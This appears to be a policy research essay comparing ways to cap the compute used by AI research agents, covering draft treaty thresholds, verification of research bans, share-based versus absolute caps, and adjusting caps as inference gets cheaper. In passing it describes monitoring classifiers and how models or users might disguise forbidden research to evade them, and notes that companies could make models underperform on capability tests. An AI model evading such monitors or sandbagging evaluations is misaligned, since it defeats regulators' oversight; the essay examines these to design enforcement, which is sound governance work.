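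A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. It is meant to prevent large improvements to these models through post-training. Many of them took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and governments can't withdraw some of them because developers have published the weights.

These limits apply to one run at a time. The example developer's monthly capacity of about 10^26 FLOP would be enough for 10,000 separate runs of nearly 10^22 FLOP each, none of which would need approval. Scher and colleagues partly address this by counting a large automated search over training settings as one training run, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by dividing a search among thousands of small models. But if agents tested thousands of unrelated ideas, each test would probably count separately, and only the restrictions on research would limit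 the work.

The draft would also require any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. One reason for setting the threshold at 16 is that a cluster that size, running at half its rated 8-bit speed, needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

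Under the 16-chip rule, a company may own any number of clusters of any size as long as it declares them and accepts monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten list the rule under regulated processing speeds, but it isn't a speed limit in the way that Aguirre's ceiling is. It would give inspectors access to a data centre used only to run research agents, but wouldn't reduce the number of agents.

Article VII, on monitoring what chips do, allows inference to continue. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using services such as the existing versions of ChatGPT, and treat this as an incentive for countries to join. The technical body could limit how fast chips perform operations, but the stated purpose is to help inspectors tell inference from forbidden training, and the draft gives no number. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which can block the training of large models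 while still allowing inference, because training needs much faster connections. Research agents could keep working on chips with slow connections, at least on tasks that didn't require large experiments.

Two other provisions could reduce inference indirectly. The two governments may limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, which would eventually reduce the number available for every purpose. If inspectors can't establish that a facility is obeying the rules, its operator must switch the chips off.

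Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, they wrote, the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if companies trained models that could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well, using more invasive methods. Anthropic's claim a year later that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development suggests that such models may be close, although people still oversaw all of that work. The case for relying on research restrictions to cover inference would therefore be weaker in an agreement signed now.

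### Limits by content

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to train them across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning governments must monitor it, or banned. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

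For research agents, this restricts what they may research instead of how much compute they may use. An agent using a single chip to look for a better training algorithm could break the agreement, while a company running agents on 50,000 chips to search for new medicines would comply. The amount of compute may still affect how likely inspectors are to find illegal research.

A rule about research topics covers work that a ceiling on compute would miss. Scher and colleagues argue that if governments limited only the size of training runs, better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Developing those algorithms can itself take little compute. In Barnett's study, about half of the improvements needed hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. A company could run many projects of that size and stay under any of the ceilings in the table.

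The draft is less clear about which research subjects it restricts. The main text of Article VIII lists improvements to training methods, while the accompanying notes say the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for inference. An agent might discover instructions that make an existing model much better at research without changing its weights. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, but the general ban on work that advances towards superintelligence might still apply. The technical body would have to decide, and researchers would need to know its decision before they started.

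The compliance checks in Article IX are mostly designed for research done by people. They include interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think tracking researchers is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Agents, however, have no employment records, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can copy them.

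### Checking what agents are working on

Scher, who led the MIRI draft, later listed 28 ways to check compliance with research bans in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), without deciding which research a treaty should ban. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. That would make the research harder to find, since copying an agent is trivial. But monitoring software closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

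One of Scher's methods is to run automated classifiers on everything that passes through a model, including the user's requests, the model's output and its use of other software. A classifier would flag signs of forbidden research and could send only those cases to a human reviewer, which would protect some of the company's secrets. AI companies already use classifiers to catch customers who break their rules, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily extend these to cover AI research. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifier had checked every job would be much harder.

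Users or the models themselves might also disguise the work. For example, a request to improve a training algorithm could look like an ordinary mathematics problem if the user removed all mention of AI. Inspectors can run classifiers only on chips they know about, and a few chips are enough to run a model. Scher therefore concludes that the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

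Governments could also control which models the chips can run, by keeping a list of either forbidden or approved models. Scher leans towards a list of approved models because testers can't reliably show that a model is unable to do research. To get a model approved, a developer might remove research material from its training data, train it to refuse such work, or try to remove that knowledge after training. All of these currently have serious weaknesses.

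The chips would also have to prove which model they were running without revealing companies' software. The closest precedent Scher cites is digital rights management, the technology publishers use to prevent unauthorised copying of films and music, which he notes has a poor track record. A list that excluded every model capable of AI research might also exclude many of the models customers find most useful, because AI research and ordinary programming require overlapping skills.

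Inspectors could still catch some forbidden work after the event. If agents in a secret facility found a better algorithm, the developer would probably want to use it in a large training run, which would need one of the big clusters that inspectors monitor. Scher proposes checking the code for such runs for undeclared methods. These checks wouldn't help if the secret facility were large enough to do the training itself.

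A cap on research inference compute would need some of the same verification methods as a ban on research. To count the chips that run research agents, an auditor has to distinguish research from other work, and a user who can disguise a job to evade a ban can do the same under a cap. But small auditing errors matter less under a cap. If a company uses its full limit of 10,000 chips for research agents and an auditor overlooks another 500, the company exceeds the limit by 5%. Under a ban, those 500 chips could run an entire forbidden research programme.

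Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if no one has tried to conceal them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of an ordinary hospital or office. The estimate rests on one study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a deliberately concealed facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected.

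A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s would add 1% to the total of a country lawfully using a million for research agents, but if the agreement banned the research altogether, the same facility could give that country a lead over everyone who complied. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, and expects it to grow as agents improve. A secret project today needs both chips and skilled people, who might talk, but it would need only the chips once agents can do the research.

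## Fixed limits compared with limits set as a share of a developer's chips

The draft treaties set their ceilings as fixed numbers, but two detailed 2026 proposals for rules on AI companies use percentages. For a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents, a share cap of 15% and an absolute cap of 150,000 initially allow the same amount of research. If the developer has 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year later, the share cap allows 375,000, while the absolute cap still allows 150,000, which is now 6% of the total.

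The regulator sets the percentage in a share cap, but the developer has considerable control over the total it applies to. Most disagreements about share caps are about that total, the denominator.

### Two proposals that use percentages

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested requiring a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve external customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The customer minimum would let companies earn revenue from the chips they take off research. Either minimum could slow research by itself if it were high enough, but Lifland and colleagues think the combination balances feasibility and safety.

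The safety floor would start at about 5%, so if the customer floor were already 70%, a company could at first use up to 25% of its compute for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile at roughly the point where AI can do all of a company's software engineering, but they disagree about whether to start sooner. A government that wanted a complete pause could raise the customer floor to 100%, and companies would have to leave idle any chips they couldn't use for customers.

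In November Dean and Larsen proposed capping capabilities research directly. They modelled a 15% cap starting in January 2027 and roughly estimate that it would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more lasting policy. They also show how the hypothetical company in their example disclosure might move its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After | Chips after, in a fleet of 1 million |
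|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 190,000 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 510,000 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | 110,000 |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 110,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 70,000 |

The "after" column uses 40,000 more chips for capabilities research than the 15% cap allows. It shows one of a range of possible settings, from faster to slower progress. Most of the compute taken from research goes to customers, so the company would need enough demand to use 320,000 more chips for customers than it does today. Under a cap, it could instead leave some of those chips idle or move them to safety research. The 70% floor is less flexible, because a company that couldn't attract enough customers would have to use fewer chips for everything else.

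Both schemes limit capabilities research as a whole, so a developer could comply by cutting only training and experiments and keep its agents running. A regulator worried mainly about agents would need a second cap on their inference, which neither scheme includes.

### What happens as the fleet grows

The main objection to a share cap is that it lets research grow as fast as the developer can buy chips. If the developer's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and it would otherwise use 64% of them for capabilities research, a share cap will soon allow much more research than a fixed limit.

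| Time since the cap began | Fleet | Research with no cap | 15% share cap | Absolute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million | 640,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 (15% of fleet) |
| One year | 2.5 million | 1.6 million | 375,000 | 150,000 (6%) |
| Two years | 6.25 million | 4 million | 937,500 | 150,000 (2.4%) |

Under the share cap, research would be back to its original 640,000 chips after about 19 months. A 5% cap would extend that to about 33 months.

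Defenders of share caps can answer that research without a cap would have grown just as fast from a much higher starting point. The 15% cap keeps research 77% below the uncapped level however large the fleet becomes. That is enough to make progress slower than it would otherwise be, but only an absolute cap keeps research at a scale that people can supervise, and even that cap loosens as agents need less compute to run.

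Research compute can jump more when a fixed cap ends than when a share cap does. Suppose a government lifted the cap after two years and the developer immediately returned to using 64% of its fleet for capabilities research. Its research compute would rise about fourfold if it had been under the share cap, but about 27-fold if it had been under the fixed cap. The jump might be smaller, because a developer that couldn't use new chips for research would probably buy fewer of them. The essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* warns that a sudden catch-up can undo part of a slowdown, and that the growing reward for breaking the limit makes it harder to enforce. It favors caps that rise over time at a rate the regulator can change.

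Lifland and colleagues also object that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. An absolute cap would shift more of the slowdown to that later period because it becomes a smaller share of a developer's chips as the developer adds more. They propose keeping the percentages but adjusting them using regular measurements of what the companies' best models can do. Companies could make their models perform badly on the tests, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the models further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

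### The same choice in emissions policy

Governments have faced a similar choice in limiting greenhouse gases. An absolute cap limits the total tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, while an intensity cap limits tonnes per unit of output, such as a megawatt-hour of electricity. The European Union's emissions trading system has an absolute cap. China's national system, which began in 2021, initially tied each power plant's allowances to the electricity it generated.

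In the standard economic analysis of emissions, an absolute cap and a cap tied to output can produce the same emissions if the regulator knows future output exactly, but they differ when the forecast is wrong. The same is true of chips. A regulator who expects a developer's fleet to reach 2.5 million chips could set either a 15% share cap or an absolute cap of 375,000 and allow the same number for research. If the fleet reaches 4 million instead, the share cap allows 600,000 research chips, while the absolute cap still allows 375,000. If the fleet reaches only 1.5 million, the share cap allows 225,000, so the absolute cap is looser. The absolute cap limits the number of research chips however large the fleet becomes, while the share cap ensures that at least 85% of the fleet is kept for other uses.

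Economists also point out that an intensity cap works like a subsidy for output, since a power plant that generates more electricity is allowed to emit more. A 15% share cap would work like a subsidy for chips that serve customers, because for every 100 of these a developer adds, it may add about 18 for research.

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a developer can switch a chip from customers to research, perhaps within a day, while electricity that a plant has already sold can't turn into carbon dioxide later. A share cap therefore encourages developers to build up chips that they could use to break the limit or to speed up their research when it ends.

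### Enlarging the denominator

A developer could also raise its allowance by adding chips it has no real use for. To gain 50,000 research chips, the developer in the example would have to add about 333,000 H100-equivalents to its fleet under a 15% cap, or a million under a 5% cap. This would be worth doing only if the extra chips were very cheap or earned money in some other way.

Chips were expensive in 2026. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites data from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis showing that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. The H100 is several years old, so a developer that added chips just to raise a share-based limit would pay a lot even for ageing hardware. But prices could fall if companies built too many data centres, and a large share cap might contribute by pushing hundreds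 of thousands of chips into the market for customers.

A regulator could remove the benefit of idle chips by leaving them out of the total, which would make a cap slightly stricter. If 7% of the example fleet is idle, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, a 15% cap allows 150,000 research chips when idle chips count and 139,500 when they don't.

Leaving out idle chips has the opposite effect on a floor. Floors of 70% and 25% would require the developer to use 950,000 of its million chips for customers and published safety research. With 70,000 chips idle, only 930,000 are running, so the developer would break the rule even if it did no capabilities research. If idle chips don't count, the floors require 883,500 chips and leave 46,500 for everything else. Lifland and colleagues must intend something like this, at least in the strictest version of their scheme, since that version lets a company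 comply with a 100% customer floor while some of its chips are idle.

Leaving idle chips out of the total gives developers a reason to keep chips busy with pointless work. An auditor could probably spot jobs that produced nothing, but would find it harder to object if the developer gave customers free use of a model or answered simple questions with a larger model than necessary. Breakdowns would also matter more. If a fault shut down 100,000 customer chips, the share of running chips that did research would rise from 15% to 16.7% without any change in the research. The developer would need a margin below the limit, or a rule that averaged the share over a long enough period. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies might publish their allocation every two weeks.

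The unit of measurement can make an even larger difference. Dean and Larsen count hours of chip time, adjusted for the type of chip. The essay on slowing AI progress instead proposes counting operations, including those in failed runs, on the grounds that chip hours are easier to game. Suppose a developer has a million chips, and its research chips perform 40% of the operations they could, while the rest, which mostly generate text, perform 10%. A 15% cap would allow 150,000 research chips if it counted chip hours, but only about 42,000 if it counted operations. A fixed cap also depends on how the regulator counts research, but not on how it counts customers' computing.

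Measurement error, however, becomes a bigger problem for an absolute cap as the fleet grows. Dean and Larsen argue that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep errors in a company's disclosure to about 6% even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be 60,000 chips in the example, more than the 50,000 that the 70/25/5 scheme leaves for capabilities research. With a fleet of 2.5 million, it would be 150,000 chips, equal to the absolute cap.

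### Which developers gain

Fixed limits and limits set as a share of a developer's chips divide the burden differently between companies. Suppose three developers of different sizes each use 64% of their chips for capabilities research.

| Developer | Fleet | Research before | 15% share cap | Absolute cap of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 million | 1,280,000 | 300,000 (77% less) | 150,000 (88% less) |
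| Medium | 1 million | 640,000 | 150,000 (77% less) | 150,000 (77% less) |
| Small | 200,000 | 128,000 | 30,000 (77% less) | 128,000 (no change) |

A cap set as a share of each developer's chips preserves the ranking among developers. A fixed cap gives every developer the same limit, so the largest developer loses the most compute and the smallest can catch up.

Whether it is good for other companies to catch up with the leaders depends on the risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any policy to avoid concentrating power in a few companies, which counts in favour of an absolute cap. According to the essay on slowing AI progress, a cap that restricts only the leaders will leave more companies close to the frontier, which makes some risks worse. More companies would have dangerous models to secure, and each would have to worry about close rivals.

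A share cap favours companies that already have many customers. A research company with 50,000 chips and no product could use only 7,500 for capabilities research, and would have to find customers, do other kinds of research or leave most of its chips idle. A regulator could exempt companies below a certain size, as the essay does with its proposed tax on research compute, which would apply only above a threshold.

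Companies with large parents could gain even more. If the medium developer belonged to a technology group with another 3 million chips, and the regulator counted the whole group's fleet, a 15% cap would allow 600,000 chips for research. The developer used 640,000 before, so it would hardly have to slow down. Counting only the chips used to develop and serve the group's AI models would prevent this, but the group could then add AI features to its other products so that their chips counted too. Lifland and colleagues say that limits on compute apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government couldn't easily use them to punish a company it disliked. The percentage would apply equally, but officials could still help or hurt particular companies by deciding which chips count.

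Companies could also reorganise to get a higher limit. Under a fixed cap of 150,000 research chips per company, the large developer could split into two companies and use 300,000 between them. Splitting would not raise the combined limit under a 15% share cap, but a merger could. If the developer bought a business that used a million chips only for customers, its research limit would rise by 150,000. The essay acknowledges that caps on individual companies would need some way of combining related companies' totals. This would deal with simple splits, but two separately owned companies that shared their research results would be harder to treat as one. To prevent companies from raising their limits through mergers, a share cap would have to exclude newly acquired chips from the total used to calculate the limit, at least for a time.

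### Domestic rules and agreements between states

Both share caps and absolute caps can let companies keep earning money from most of their chips, so this is not a reason to prefer percentages for domestic rules. In the example, both limits initially leave 850,000 chips for customers and other uses. But a share cap gives companies more incentive to expand, because a company that wins more customers is also allowed to do more research. This makes a share cap easier for companies to accept but less effective at limiting research. If the aim is to ensure customers get the chips, an allocation floor does so more directly than either kind of cap.

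An equal percentage limit preserves the existing gap between countries. ChinaTalk estimates that the top US companies have access to roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese companies, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. If the US companies had 16 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese companies had 1 million, and both groups used 64% for capabilities research, the US companies would still use 16 times as much for that research.

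| Limit | US research chips | Chinese research chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.24 million | 640,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 15% in both countries | 2.4 million | 150,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 150,000 in each country | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 15% in the US only | 2.4 million | 640,000 | 3.75 to 1 |

China would have little reason to accept a rule that fixed the ratio at 16 to 1, especially as export controls limit how fast it can add chips. An equal absolute cap would give the two countries parity, but the US would have to cut its research compute by more than 98% and China by 77%. A higher cap might be easier to agree on. At 640,000 chips each, for instance, China would make no immediate cut and the US would still lose its lead in research compute. The last row of the table gives some support to the argument that the US could act alone for a while, but it assumes that Chinese fleets don't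 grow.

Inspectors would have to account for every chip under either kind of limit. With an absolute cap, however, the two governments need to agree on only one number, and neither can raise its allowance by exaggerating its civilian use. The governments would still have to decide whose limit applies to chips that one country's companies rent in another. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026.

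Lifland and colleagues would nonetheless use broadly the same measures internationally as domestically, including minimum shares. They worry more about the end of an international agreement than the end of domestic measures, because the agreement could last for decades while both countries accumulated chips they weren't using for capabilities research. If it then collapsed, both countries could put all of those chips into a race at once.

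### Combining the two forms

A regulator could apply both limits and enforce whichever is lower. If the limits were 15% and 150,000 chips, the small developer in the earlier example could use 30,000 chips, and the medium and large developers could use 150,000 each. Once a developer had a million chips, buying more would not raise its limit. But this combination would be the strictest option for every developer, and it would hold small companies to a limit meant to control large ones.

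If the absolute cap is set higher, it serves as a backstop that matters only if the fleet grows. Suppose the share cap is 15% and the absolute cap is 250,000 chips. The medium developer starts with a limit of 150,000 chips and reaches the absolute cap when its fleet passes about 1.67 million, which takes a little under seven months at 2.5-fold annual growth. Until then, the regulator can see how the share cap is working. After that, buying more chips no longer raises the limit.

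In the essay on slowing AI progress, the progressive tax below the absolute cap would discourage the least valuable research first and fall on companies that a cap alone wouldn't affect. The limit on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole annual allowance into one model. A company could also earn a higher cap by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of moving faster. This would reward safety work, but it would require the official judgement that a simple numerical cap was meant to avoid.

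A government could instead set a national total and divide it among developers. Splitting a company would no longer increase the country's research compute. The total would also address the spread of ideas between companies through published research and other channels, which the essay identifies as a weakness of company limits. The method of division would matter a great deal. Suppose the total is 480,000 chips, 15% of the three developers' combined fleet, and the medium developer has been more cautious than the others, using only 40% of its chips for capabilities research.

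| Method of division | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| In proportion to fleet | 300,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| In proportion to past capabilities research | 340,000 | 106,000 | 34,000 |

Dividing the total according to past research would penalise the medium developer for its caution, which conflicts with another of Fist and colleagues' criteria, that policy shouldn't put more careful companies at a disadvantage. It would also give companies a reason to expand their research before the rule took effect. Giving each developer an equal amount would let the small developer do more capabilities research than the 128,000 chips' worth it did before. Under any of these methods, the government would have to hold back part of the total for new companies.

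Developers would take a legal risk if they divided the total among themselves. The US law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown by competitors as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. The firm therefore considers government involvement, and possibly new legislation, important.

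Governments could also let developers buy and sell their allowances, as power companies do under emissions trading. A developer with little use for its allowance could sell it to one that valued it more, and the national total would stay the same. This works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm wherever a plant emits it. According to the essay, trading would probably work less well for AI, because computing power at a frontier company isn't interchangeable with computing power at a startup. If the small developer sold its 30,000 chips' worth of allowance to the large one, total research would be unchanged, but the most advanced company would have 10% more compute for developing its next model. A regulator could limit how much any one company may hold, or make buyers give up part of each allowance, but either rule would reduce the gains from trading.

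## Adjusting a cap as running models gets cheaper

An absolute cap stops a developer from doing more research by buying more chips, but the developer can still get more research out of the chips it is allowed to use. If a better method lets each chip run twice as many agents, a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents allows twice as much work as before.

### What a cap on chips leaves free

The research that agents can do under a cap is roughly the product of three factors:

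research output = chips × model output per unit of compute × research value per unit of output

The cap fixes only the number of chips. If each unit of compute produces three times as much output after a year, and each unit of output is worth 50% more, the same chips do 4.5 times as much research.

Developers can get more output from the same compute by training a small model to imitate a larger one, deleting parts of a model that contribute little, or storing its internal numbers less precisely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that such techniques can cut the compute a model needs to answer a request while maintaining or improving its performance.

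New chips can have the same effect, even though H100-equivalents are meant to adjust for them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The chips could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier for each unit of computing power that a regulator would count.

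A better model's output is more valuable for research when the model makes fewer mistakes or solves problems that earlier models couldn't. Better models also tend to use more compute per task. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, attributes the rising cost per task to models completing longer tasks. It finds that current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't grown.

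Under a constant cap, a developer can therefore complete fewer tasks but produce more research. If this year's best model needs three times as much compute per task as last year's, the developer can complete only a third as many tasks on the same chips. But if each task is worth five times as much to the developer, research output still rises by two-thirds. A regulator worried about supervising large numbers of agents might nonetheless see the cap as getting stricter, because fewer tasks are being run.

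### How fast the cost is falling

Estimates of how fast running models gets cheaper differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes its measure as the price per token at equal performance, from April 2023 to March 2025. The price per token can exaggerate the fall in cost because many newer models write long chains of reasoning, so they use more tokens to answer the same question.

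In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. Their main results cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

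Those figures are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 2.4 to 11.5 for the science questions and 5.3 to 25.9 for the mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test and the closest of the three to what research agents do. They estimated a 4.7-fold fall, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. The cost also fell faster among stronger models. It fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on the science questions, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Research agents usually run on strong models, so an average across all models might understate how fast a cap loosens.

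More recently, in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. In the underlying study, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, including which model to use and how long it reasons.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using a different measure, an index of list prices across the whole market for text and code models, adjusted for capability. The index fell about 40% a year per token from January 2025 to July 2026, so the same money bought about 1.7 times as much as a year earlier. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave figures between 1.4 and 2.4. The index didn't fall in the last seven months of the period.

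Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't establish whether it had risen or fallen. One version of his index rose and another fell, and every version's margin of error was wide enough to be consistent with no change. The main problem was the token counts for each task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had measured them only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to earlier months. His task data also included only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had identified as the cheapest at some level of performance, so his result doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall they found.

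The lowest price for a given level of performance matters more for a research cap than the market average, because a developer can choose which of its models to run. But all these figures come from prices charged to customers, so they partly reflect changes in profit margins and leave out any efficient models that a developer keeps for itself.

Some researchers have estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency separately from improvements in chips. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about 3-fold a year. The law journal article cites a doubling of efficiency every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. Both estimates are for training, and the efficiency of inference may improve at a different rate.

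| Source | What it measures | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Price per token at equal performance | 9 to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a level of performance | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10-fold, by their summary |
| Zhu, per token | List prices across the market, adjusted for capability | About 1.7-fold |
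| Zhu, per task | The same, for a completed task | Not established |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | About 3-fold |

### Counting hardware gains twice

A regulator couldn't simply lower the cap in proportion to one of the price figures, because part of the fall in price comes from cheaper computing power, which a cap in H100-equivalents already takes into account. Suppose a new chip costs the same as an H100 and does twice as much work. The price of running a model on it halves, but the chip also counts as two H100-equivalents. A developer at the cap that switched to the new chips could use only half as many, so it could do no more research than before. If the regulator also halved the cap because prices had halved, the developer could do only half as much research.

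Gundlach and colleagues removed this effect by dividing their figures by 1.43, which assumes that the cost of computing power falls 30% a year. That is close to the trend cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), in which the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years. Gundlach and colleagues also made separate estimates for models that anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to these models, so competition should keep profit margins small. Their estimates for the science questions give very different results after two years when applied to a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

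| What the estimate includes | Yearly fall | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fall in price | 5.32-fold | About 3,500 |
| The fall without hardware gains | 3.72-fold | About 7,200 |
| The same, for downloadable models only | 3.22-fold | About 9,600 |

Counting hardware improvements twice would halve the cap in two years. Adjusting the cap by the full fall in price would be right only if the cap were stated in dollars, because a fixed budget buys more computing power each year.

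A regulator could also make the opposite error by removing every improvement in hardware from its estimate. H100-equivalents usually reflect how many operations a chip can perform, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that new chips run agents better than this implies. The regulator's estimate would miss that extra gain. The 3-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues probably includes some of it, because they subtracted only the general improvement in performance per dollar.

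### The formula and its errors

Once the regulator has an estimate, it can lower the cap by a formula:

cap at time t = initial cap ÷ g^t

Here t is the number of years since the cap began, and g is the factor by which useful output per H100-equivalent grows each year. If g is 3, a developer needs a third as many chips after a year to do the same work, so the regulator divides the cap by 3.

| g | Cap at the start | After one year | After two years | Time for the cap to halve |
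|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 33,300 | 11,100 | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 100,000 | 16,700 | 2,800 | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.6 months |

All three values are plausible. The estimate from Gundlach and colleagues for downloadable models is close to 3, and Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in price gives about 9 after the same hardware adjustment. The 31-fold fall among the highest-scoring models would mean a g of about 22, which would leave only about 200 chips after two years.

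Mistakes in g compound. If the regulator uses 3 and the true figure is 10, after two years the developer has 11,100 chips, each doing 100 times as much work as at the start, so the cap allows 11 times the original amount of research. If the regulator uses 10 and the true figure is 3, the cap allows only 9% of the original amount. Even a single estimate of g can span a wide range. The 90% interval for downloadable models on the science questions, adjusted for hardware, is 1.5 to 6.8, which would put the cap anywhere from about 42,000 chips to 2,200.

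Frequent checks of the figure limit the damage. If the regulator started with a rate of 3, discovered after six months that the true rate was 10, and reset the cap, research would have grown 1.8-fold instead of 11-fold. A regulator could also write a low value of g into law and let officials tighten the cap further when they had good evidence. The cap would probably be too loose for a while, but an overestimate of g wouldn't accidentally shut down most of a company's research.

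Progress is also uneven. In Zhu's index, half the fall in token prices over a year and a half came in just two of those months, because new models were released then. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training about 7-fold. A steadily falling cap would be too strict before an advance like that and too loose afterwards.

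The formula also holds only part of research output constant, because the estimates of g cover only the cost of work that models could already do. If a new model can solve problems that no number of older models could, a regulator needs to lower the cap further to hold research output constant, and nobody has a good measure of how much further.

A cap that keeps falling eventually becomes too small to enforce. Dean and Larsen consider an auditing error of 6% achievable. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, and a cap that starts at 100,000 chips would fall below it in less than six months if g is 3. Scher and colleagues raise the same problem for their limit on unmonitored clusters. Without a ban on research into better algorithms, they would have to divide the limit by 3 each year to keep up with algorithmic progress. A limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents would fall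 below a single H100 within three years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually need monitoring.

### Letting officials revise the number

A law could let officials change the cap when they think it necessary, instead of using a formula. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the United States and China both approve keeping it longer. A cap on research inference compute could use the same procedure.

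This would let officials react to a sudden advance in days. The technical body would have some evidence to act on, because it would monitor medium-sized training runs and could see whether models were becoming more capable for the same compute. But a lasting change would depend on two governments with different interests. If American developers had found a more efficient way to run agents, the US would have a reason to block a lower cap. Companies also couldn't predict how many chips they would have from one year to the next.

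The EU's AI Act has a slower procedure for revising its threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission may raise or lower it through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission writes under powers the original law gives it and that Parliament or the member states can block. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, each year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state agency update the thresholds itself, but the governor vetoed it.

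In the US, Congress could speed up revisions by letting an agency put a new threshold into effect before taking public comments. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends this kind of flexibility and suggests requiring periodic reviews. It cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules if the law gave them a clear interval. Even a yearly review could be too slow, because a constant cap might loosen quickly. A change would wait six months on average for a yearly review, and at a g of 10, the research that the cap allowed would grow about 3-fold in that time.

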